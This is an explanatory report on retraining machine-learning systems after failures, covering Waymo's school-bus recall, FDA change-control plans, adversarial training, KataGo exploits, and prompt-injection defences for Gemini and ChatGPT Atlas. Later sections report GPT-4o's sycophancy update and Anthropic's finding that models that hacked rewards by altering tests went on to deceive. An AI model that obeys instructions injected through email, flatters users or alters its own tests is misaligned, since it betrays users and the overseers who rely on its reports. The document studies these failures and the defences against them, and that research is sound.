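| NHTSA (Waymo's recall report) | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 citations linked to the fault |
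| Austin ISD | Start of the school year to November 20, 2025 | 19 violations |

Waymo counted only citations it had traced to the fault in the August release. The other violations may have had different causes, or Waymo may not have known of them.

The district wrote that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of November 5, which said that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may have been running the old software. Violations after that date are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, and puts the total by then at 24.

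The violation on January 12 seems to have had a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

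This time, the software apparently could not reliably identify what its sensors detected, and a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. It had not given priority to clearing the way. Retraining might make such requests for help rarer, but better instructions or a second assistant's opinion might also have prevented this incident. Waymo has not said whether it uses remote assistants' answers as training labels. If it does, a mistake like this one could teach the network to ignore a bus's signals.

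There are other signs of more than one fault. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some cars didn't stop at all (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo's recall report covers cars that had stopped or were stopping, then moved off too early. Even if a hotfix completely corrected that fault, cars could still pass buses for other reasons.

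### New data from seven buses

Waymo collected new data in early December, when it brought two cars to a four-hour session in a parking lot. Hafezizadeh provided the lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. He described the session as a test of the software, while Waymo called it "collaborative data collection" on light patterns and conditions. The company presumably wanted examples that its existing data lacked. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed, but Waymo may not have used the new data by then.

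At a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company was "incorporating those learnings into our systems" (Medill on the Hill, *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate*, 2026). That could mean retraining a network, correcting a rule or building better simulated buses. Even if Waymo trained a network on the recordings, the network would learn little about a bus half hidden by traffic from seven buses in a parking lot. If Waymo also tested the network on those recordings, a good result would be weak evidence that it could handle other buses.

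### Did the repair work?

Almost a year after the update, on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed, and it is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

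Without that total, we can't tell whether the cars improved. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and far more time has passed since. Suppose NHTSA had found 15 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 40 weeks of school. Most would have come after the repair, yet the rate would have fallen from 1.7 a week to 0.6. A growing fleet would also meet more buses. NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the number needed to calculate a proper failure rate.

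Austin's counts suggest a partial improvement. The district calculated that Waymo's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week up to November 20. It recorded five more by mid-January, which is about 0.6 a week, or 0.8 excluding two weeks of winter holiday. With numbers this small, chance could explain some of the fall. The counts also cannot account for NHTSA's finding, because at most ten of Austin's 24 violations came after November 5. NHTSA must have counted later incidents, incidents in other places, or incidents in Waymo's own records.

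Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, that is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holiday, and some incidents do not lead to citations. Waymo found the first known incident through its own monitoring and was not cited for it.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers is also difficult. Austin's police had cited more than 7,000 vehicles for passing school buses, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. But a police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The second comparison is harsh on Waymo because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. Still, a software error in one car can occur in every car with the same release, and a fine for one car does not correct the software in any of them.

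### Waymo's own account of its learning loop

Waymo's automated loop should catch such errors. The Critic flags poor driving, and the company then retrains and tests in simulation. This description of the loop comes from Waymo.

According to Waymo, the loop starts with large "teacher" models for driving, simulation and criticism. They are too big to run in a car or to evaluate hundreds of millions of miles, so the company trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. The teacher version of the Critic produces training signals and helps build test sets, while the student version analyses driving logs. A correction to the driving teacher therefore reaches the cars only if the student also learns it.

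Another, faster loop runs entirely in simulation. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the driving model acts, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its weights. The simulated traffic reacts to the car, whereas traffic in a replayed recording can't. In a replay, if the model brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may drive straight through it. By Waymo's figures, the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones.

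The cars also have a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. It should have stopped a car from passing a school bus, unless it lacked the relevant rule or used the same wrong information about the bus as the driving model. Waymo does not explain which of these happened.

Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before a safety-relevant update, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony* to the Senate, said that the leads of twelve evaluation methods report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a board of Peña, the chief product officer and one of the co-chief executives. Peña said that Waymo issues no software updates without this review. If that was already true in August 2025, the release that caused the school bus fault passed the review.

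This isn't surprising, because the fault arose from an interaction between new predictions and an old feature. To find it before release, testers would have needed a simulated bus that stayed still long enough for the software to determine that the car was blocking the bus. Peña also cited an outside audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's method for building safety arguments follows industry standards. Such an audit is useful, but it doesn't test how the cars behave near buses.

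### Approving the retraining procedure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a maker changes a medical device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. These submissions are slow and expensive for makers who want to retrain a network often. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting makers describe planned changes in advance, and a 2022 law authorised it to accept such plans.

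The maker submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan have three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their effects.

A hypothetical program finds broken wrists on X-rays. Its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the network on images from those scanners. The first part of the plan would describe this change and its limits. The second, the modification protocol, would set out how the maker will collect images, who will label them, how it will retrain the network, which tests the new version must pass and how hospitals will receive it. The third would weigh the benefits against risks such as worse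 results on the old scanners. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) explains that the FDA asks makers to justify the reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) and to keep test data isolated from development.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can retrain and release new versions without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol and each version passes. If a version fails, non-binding guidance recommends that the maker record the failure and not release that version, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). A change outside the plan, such as extending the program from wrists to ankles, may still need a new submission.

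The passing mark should take sample size into account. Suppose the plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the share of broken wrists that the program finds, to be above 80%. For a version that finds 86% of the breaks in n patients, the lower end is approximately

0.86 − 1.96 √(0.86 × 0.14 / n)

With 400 patients this is 82.6%, so the version passes. With 50 patients it is 76.4%, and the same performance would fail. A maker who promises separate results for small groups of patients therefore has to collect far more test data or accept a weaker standard for those groups.

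*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same preset targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The makers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

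### Few plans and little reported retraining

Of 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that a later study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most makers of AI devices do not use these plans, which the study called a "missed opportunity".

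Makers may see little need for a plan if they rarely retrain. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined 416 AI devices and found that makers had reported at least one update for 101 of them, but retraining on new data for only six. The makers of three of the six said how much data they had used. For one, a heart ultrasound program, the maker had added 30% more training data from three ultrasound devices and two clinics. More than six devices may have been retrained, since the makers of 22 reported changes to the model without specifying them. But the cost of a new submission also seems likely to have discouraged retraining, which is the problem the plans are meant to solve.

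In Europe, too, updating a model can trigger a new assessment of the device, so makers often leave the model unchanged once the device is on sale, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The EU's AI Act already exempts retraining from a new assessment if the maker foresaw it in the first one, and the proposed reform would introduce plans like the American ones. Such plans cover only changes that a maker can predict, and new kinds of failure are often unpredictable.

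### Correction after failure or approval beforehand

The school bus case shows that the main advantage of correcting a system after it fails is speed. Waymo could install its hotfix within weeks, without waiting for permission, even though nobody had foreseen the fault. A device maker whose plan didn't cover the necessary change might have to prepare a new submission while the faulty version stayed in use or came off the market. But Waymo didn't have to wait for permission to release the August update either, and that update put children near the buses at risk until the company noticed.

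Prior approval would have prevented the fault only if the plan had included the right test. A plan for improving predictions of other road users might have required thousands of simulated miles without requiring any school buses in them. If it had required 500 varied encounters with stopped school buses and no violations, a version that passed would probably have a failure rate below 0.6% per encounter. A version with a 0.6% failure rate would pass only about 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰). This estimate applies only to encounters like those in the test, and a large fleet could still commit many violations at a 0.6% failure rate.

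A test with a preset passing mark would have been most useful after the hotfix. Waymo reported "successful validation" in its recall report but gave no passing mark, and a year later NHTSA was still asking whether the remedy was adequate. If Waymo had stated beforehand how many violations per thousand encounters it would accept, outsiders could have judged the repair within months. Setting such a limit would not have required advance approval of every update. Peña asked Congress to make companies document a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their cars are safe, which could include these limits.

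The case for prior approval is stronger in medicine, because correcting a failure afterward depends on somebody noticing and reporting it, and medical failures are often harder to see. A camera on the bus records a violation as it happens. If a program misses early lung disease, the patient may not learn of it for years, and the doctor may never connect the error with a software update.

Both arrangements also involve automated judges. Waymo relies on its Critic, and makers of medical systems have begun to use language models to assess other models' answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that makers should document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a judge selects under an authorised plan. The FDA's guidance on these plans sets no validation thresholds for the judges, and in a 2026 discussion paper the agency asked how a machine-based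 supervisor should be evaluated.

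## Repeated retraining against attackers

Attackers adapt when a network is retrained. School buses did not change their lights to get around Waymo's update, nor do people who bar their sevens change their handwriting when the post office retrains its network. But suppose a thief prints address labels with digits that people read one way and the network reads another, so that parcels go to the wrong town. The engineers can retrain the network on those labels, but the thief can then try new designs until one works.

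Rare failures also matter more once someone is looking for them. If the network misreads only one possible label in a million, ordinary customers will hardly ever have a problem, but a thief who finds that label can print it thousands of times. Accuracy on logged pictures doesn't measure this risk, so researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the network fail. A static test uses attacks prepared in advance, often against an older version. In an adaptive test, the attacker can try attacks on the new version and revise them.

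### Training on the worst case

Engineers can add generated test inputs to the training data once, like any other new examples. In adversarial training, they generate new ones throughout. The aim is to minimise the average loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within some limit, a formulation that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017:

min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ max(δ ∈ Δ) ℓ(w; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

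Here ℓ is the loss on one picture, δ is a change to its pixels, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. For example, Δ might contain every change that makes no pixel more than 0.05 brighter or darker, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each round starts with a batch of ordinary pictures. Keeping the weights fixed, a program looks for the allowed change to each picture that raises the loss most. Finding the true maximum is usually impractical, so the program makes a series of small changes that each raise the loss, keeping the total change within the limit. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their correct labels. The adjusted network has different weak points, so the next round needs new changes. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

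A small calculation shows how much the search for harmful changes matters. Suppose a network correctly reads a 7 in a picture of 784 pixels (28 by 28) with a margin of 1.0, and changing any pixel's brightness by 0.05 raises or lowers the margin by 0.0015. If every pixel changes in the harmful direction, the margin falls by 784 × 0.0015, or about 1.18, and the network misreads the picture. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically moves by only about 0.04.

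Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Active Learning*, tested the method on four image datasets with limited labelling budgets. Networks trained in the ordinary way classified fewer than 0.2% of adversarial pictures correctly, even when their accuracy on ordinary pictures approached 100%. With adversarial training, the figure ranged from 2.35% to 63.85%. None of the existing metrics for selecting inputs produced more robust networks than random selection did, although some improved accuracy on ordinary pictures. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the metrics, which select particular kinds of picture, such as uncertain ones, rather than a representative sample. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, propose a way to rank adversarial pictures so that engineers can first test those most likely to cause failures and retrain on them.

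### The limits of the protection and its cost

Adversarial training protects only against changes in Δ, and only to the extent that the search has explored them. A thief who draws a thin line across a label may change a few pixels by 0.9, which exceeds a limit of 0.05, so the training gives no assurance about that label. If the search keeps finding the same weak point, training leaves the others unfixed.

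Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network identifies 95% of digits from their main strokes, and hundreds of faint cues raise this to 99%. If an attacker can reverse all the faint cues within the limit, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore them, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures falls back to 95%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found an inherent trade-off of this kind in some settings. Shi, Lin and colleagues argue that the trade-off isn't a general rule, because they saw no noticeable loss when they retrained Google's language model Gemini.

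Text has no obvious equivalent of a brightness limit, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers who retrain language models against attacks therefore rely on people or other programs to find inputs that make the models fail.

### A text filter and its human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used human attackers in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. The researchers chose this task because ordinary people can easily recognise a failure, meaning an injury that the classifier let through.

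The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages from fan fiction, then retrained it after each of three rounds of attacks. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. In the second, the researchers had GPT-3 reword successful attacks, which added 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors produced another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Each time, the researchers removed as many of the original passages as they added, so the later classifiers did not benefit from more training data.

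| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minutes to find a failure by hand | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Retraining roughly doubled the work of finding a failure, with no visible loss of performance on ordinary text. But a better tool cancelled most of that gain. Contractors who used it needed only six minutes more to break the retrained classifier than they had needed to break the original by hand.

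Retraining did little to reduce the number of missed injuries, since the original classifier did just as well. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the low number to a very strict threshold. In use, the filter blocked any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which also removed a quarter of the harmless ones. In the training rounds, contractors only had to get a score below 5%, so breaking the filter at its final setting was probably harder than the times suggest.

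Most of the remaining failures were milder, with injuries that a reader had to infer. This may be partly because contractors did the searching. The researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors had when they attacked the classifier themselves, in part because they used different strategies. They also tried to train a language model to do the attacking, but did not succeed. OpenAI did this on a large scale four years later.

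### Nine rounds of Go

Go looks much easier to defend. The rules limit an attacker to legal moves, and a program does not have to sacrifice ordinary strength to resist attacks, because in every game it already faces an opponent trying to beat it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a network with a search through possible continuations, and plays better when it searches further.

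An attacking program beat a 2022 version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, although the attacker was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. The attacker led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo misjudged the danger until the group was lost. People can learn this trap and easily teach beginners to avoid it.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games (0.08% at first) from positions where the trap was under way. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo gradually became immune to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won again, though each gain in its win rate took more computation than before.

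In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They also ran a more thorough defence of their own, with nine rounds. In each, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, a form of replay meant to preserve its general skill.

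| Defended program | New attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring trap, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring trap, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
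| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The nine-round program lost only a few percent of its games against attackers it had already faced. But a new attacker, which had never played the versions from earlier rounds, won 81% of its games even when the program searched 512 positions, well above the level at which KataGo is superhuman. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

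That percentage must include KataGo's original training, because within the nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. Learning to beat a known attacker therefore took relatively little computation, but each defence covered little more than the attacks KataGo had trained on. All nine attackers used the ring trap, with differences in size and position that hardly matter to a person. Retraining had corrected successive groups of mispredictions without removing the fault that caused them.

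The defence did help. The fresh attacker won almost no games when the program searched 4,096 positions, while the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, a different kind of network, to see whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games with the same sort of trap.

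### Hostile instructions in email and web pages

Language-model agents read email, web pages and documents, then act for their users. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in this material, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. The agent has to ignore these instructions and use the rest of the material. It can't refuse to continue, as it could if the user made a harmful request, because the user still wants the original task done, such as summarising an email.

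To defend Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues built a varied set of conversations and inserted attacks that had succeeded in tests. They paired each conversation with a response that carried out the user's request and nothing else, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. They also used reinforcement learning, as Waymo does with its driving model. They included attacks on an email tool but left out attacks on a calendar tool, to see whether the protection would carry over to it.

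Attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded on 92% of 1,799 prompts against that model, but on only 18% against Gemini 2.5. The team then ran three automatic attack methods directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best attack from each method made the model leak a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, 2.0 | Email, 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 | Calendar, 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
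| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points (Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%). Some protection carried over to the calendar, but one method still succeeded almost every time there. The researchers write that without the adaptive tests they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it is. Even these tests may overstate its robustness, because the team used the same three methods to produce the training attacks. They tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, and those safeguards should make real attacks harder.

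In the worst case, a simple addition to the prompt helped more than retraining. After the untrusted text, the team added a warning not to reveal private information. With this warning, the strongest attack method succeeded against the calendar tool 10.8% of the time on the older model and 6.2% on the retrained one. The warning might fail against more complicated attacks, and it could interfere when a user does want to share private information. As evidence that retraining did not reduce the model's ordinary ability, Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. A comparison with the same model trained without the attacks would have been more informative.

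### Retraining as routine practice

OpenAI repeatedly retrains the agent built into its Atlas web browser to resist new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to find attacks, with a simulator that shows how the agent would respond to each attempt. In one example, a hostile email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks that worked against the current version, released the new version to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it.

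The company gave no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. It also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Six months later, researchers at LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into bypassing their safeguards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

In July 2026, OpenAI presented a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that models trained on a limited collection of attacks overfit and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The team therefore trained an attacking model and several defending models together. They rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them. They also rewarded the defenders for finishing their tasks, which discouraged them from giving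 up. Using several different defenders kept the attacker from specialising in the quirks of one.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, in which the attack is in the user's own message, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability.

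This is strong evidence that retraining works against a powerful, known attacker, but weaker evidence about new ones, since GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. KataGo also did well against the attackers from its own training, until someone trained a new one. A similar test here would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure how much computation it needed. The 0.05% figure also doesn't apply to email and web pages. OpenAI reports accuracy above 97% on several tests of indirect injection, so up to 3% of cases could be failures, and an attacker who can send thousands of emails may need only one to work.

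### When more attacks give a weaker defence

A large collection of successful attacks may contain very few ideas. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic attack tools on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. Both copies were tested with three kinds of attack not used in the retraining, on 40 tasks where the undefended model was known to be weak. The last row of the table gives the result for the most successful of the three.

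| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training tasks on which attacks succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker agent. The gap of eight tasks in 40 could be chance (p is about 0.06 if the two results are treated as separate samples), but Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

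He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, it earns its reward by repeating it. Both tools check for variety, but they do so by comparing wording, so a tool can pass by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The film reviews showed similar repetition, where many mispredictions found with one metric belonged to only two groups.

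PIPETTE, the team's own system, sorts successful attacks by strategy and gives the attacking model an extra reward for finding a new strategy. During retraining, it gives the agent feedback on individual words and actions, because a single score for a whole task can teach the agent to stop whenever something looks suspicious. After retraining, prepared attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times per task hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 weak spots, depending on the model. These are the best results against adaptive attackers among the cases here, but with only 40 tasks, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of several percent. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%.

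### Would enough rounds be enough?

If every round of retraining removes some failures, enough rounds could leave none that an attacker has the resources to find. For example, if a model has 1,000 faults and each round removes a fifth of those that remain, about 134 would be left after nine rounds and fewer than one after 31. For this to happen, retraining on a few examples must correct the whole fault behind them without creating others. The developer's search must also reach the faults that attackers would find, and new tools and uses must not add faults faster than retraining removes them.

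Some evidence is encouraging. Attacks on Ziegler's final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining had created few new failures. KataGo could still defend against old attackers as it learned to defend against new ones. Because defending against a fixed attack takes so little compute, Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks. They suggest looking for faster ways to produce those attacks.

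But Go also gives the best reason for doubt, because retraining on a few examples did not correct the whole fault, even though a beginner can learn the correction from a short explanation. If each round of retraining removes only one version of the ring trap, removing them all would take an enormous number of rounds, because a Go board allows that many versions.

Language allows far more attacks, and Shi and colleagues call listing them all intractable. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that swindlers use on people. Whether such a message is hostile can depend on what the user wanted, so no fixed list of forbidden texts would cover these attacks. OpenAI also found new threats as it scaled up GPT-Red's training, so its earlier searches had not found every failure.

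Retraining could succeed without removing every failure if finding one took too much effort. In Ziegler's experiment, three rounds of retraining doubled the time needed to find a failure with the tool, from 13 to 26 minutes. Raising it to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about twelve more doublings, or 36 rounds at the same pace, and there is no evidence that the pace would hold. Automation reduces the effort, and an attack that succeeds once may work against every copy of a model.

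Developers could measure this directly by training a fresh attacker from the same starting point after each round and recording how much computation it needs to succeed half the time. If the computation required kept multiplying from round to round, that would strongly support the hopeful argument. A falling success rate for old attacks doesn't, since KataGo's old attackers also stopped winning. Until someone shows such growth, agents need protection that doesn't depend on having anticipated the attack. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task allows it, and to check what it is about to do before they approve a purchase or an email.

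## Evaluation suites and the retraining of language models

An attack on an email agent either works or fails, so developers can count successes before and after retraining. Other faults in language models are harder to count. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users, for example, may never give a clearly wrong answer. Developers usually detect such a fault only if they have an evaluation suite for it, which is a set of test prompts with a way to score the answers.

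### How a company retrains a chatbot

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the models in ChatGPT are updated. OpenAI starts with a base model trained on a large amount of text and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a grader rates the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

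Fine-tuning requires good example answers, while reinforcement learning requires only a way to rate answers, so it can improve a model at tasks for which nobody has written a solution. But the model learns whatever raises the rating, including anything the grader rates highly by mistake. OpenAI therefore combines several ratings, called reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

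Evaluation suites influence the retrained model at two stages. During development, engineers test many small training changes separately and combine the ones they want to keep. Before release, they test the combined model, and a bad result on some tests blocks the launch. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress. Engineers can put off work on faults that no blocking test covers.

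### The sycophancy update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it explained in a second report that the update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

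A small calculation shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal gives an answer the rating q, and signals that favour agreeable answers give it the rating f. If the second kind makes up a share s of the total, the reward is

R = (1 − s) q + s f

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the reward for an answer is (1 − s)q + sf. A frank answer has q = 0.8 and f = 0.5, and a flattering one has q = 0.6 and f = 0.9. When s is 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours frankness. Engineers then make two changes that each add 0.1 to s. Each change passes when tested alone, because the frank answer still scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. Together, the changes raise s to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

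The results of OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease, and it released the update.

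The comparison with users could hardly have revealed the fault, because one of its measures was the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well on this measure even if its answers are merely flattering.

OpenAI made its first repairs without retraining the model. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. For later versions, it planned to refine the training, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and add sycophancy tests to the release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment.

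The case supports two diagnoses. If the main problem was a missing test, a sycophancy suite should prevent a repeat. But the testers had noticed something, and the company overruled them because the numbers were good. If that was the main problem, a new suite would catch sycophancy but leave the company just as likely to miss the next fault that nobody has measured. OpenAI partly accepts both diagnoses. Its explanation of the training is only an "early assessment", and neither report describes retraining the model without the new reward signal, which would test that explanation.

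Developers can find faults that no suite covers by looking for them in real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to examine users' responses for signs that a model has done something wrong, and to diagnose the fault. This should work well when users object, but sycophancy is harder to catch this way because people who enjoy being flattered have no reason to complain.

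### Safety training that worked only in chat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high rating by cheating, for instance by altering the tests a program is supposed to pass. The Anthropic models learned to do this during reinforcement learning, and then misbehaved in other ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to show others, such as deceiving users or giving harmful advice.

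*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Anthropic team's attempt to correct the models. The team used chat-like prompts for ordinary safety training, in which human judgments of the model's answers guide reinforcement learning. It then tested the models in chat and in agent tasks, including realistic sessions with the programming assistant Claude Code. Misbehaviour fell to zero in the chat-like tests, but in some agent tests up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained.

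A team that tested only in chat would have concluded that the repair was complete. The training prompts determined where the correction worked. Similarly, networks retrained on one cluster of film reviews corrected most errors in that cluster but few in the others. However, the 70% is the worst result among several agent tests, and it doesn't show whether more of the same training would eventually have carried over to agent tasks.

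A different remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable in these tasks. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so a model rewarded for cheating picks up the other conduct too. Permission to cheat breaks the association, so the remedy is meant to reduce this spread rather than the cheating itself. Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude.

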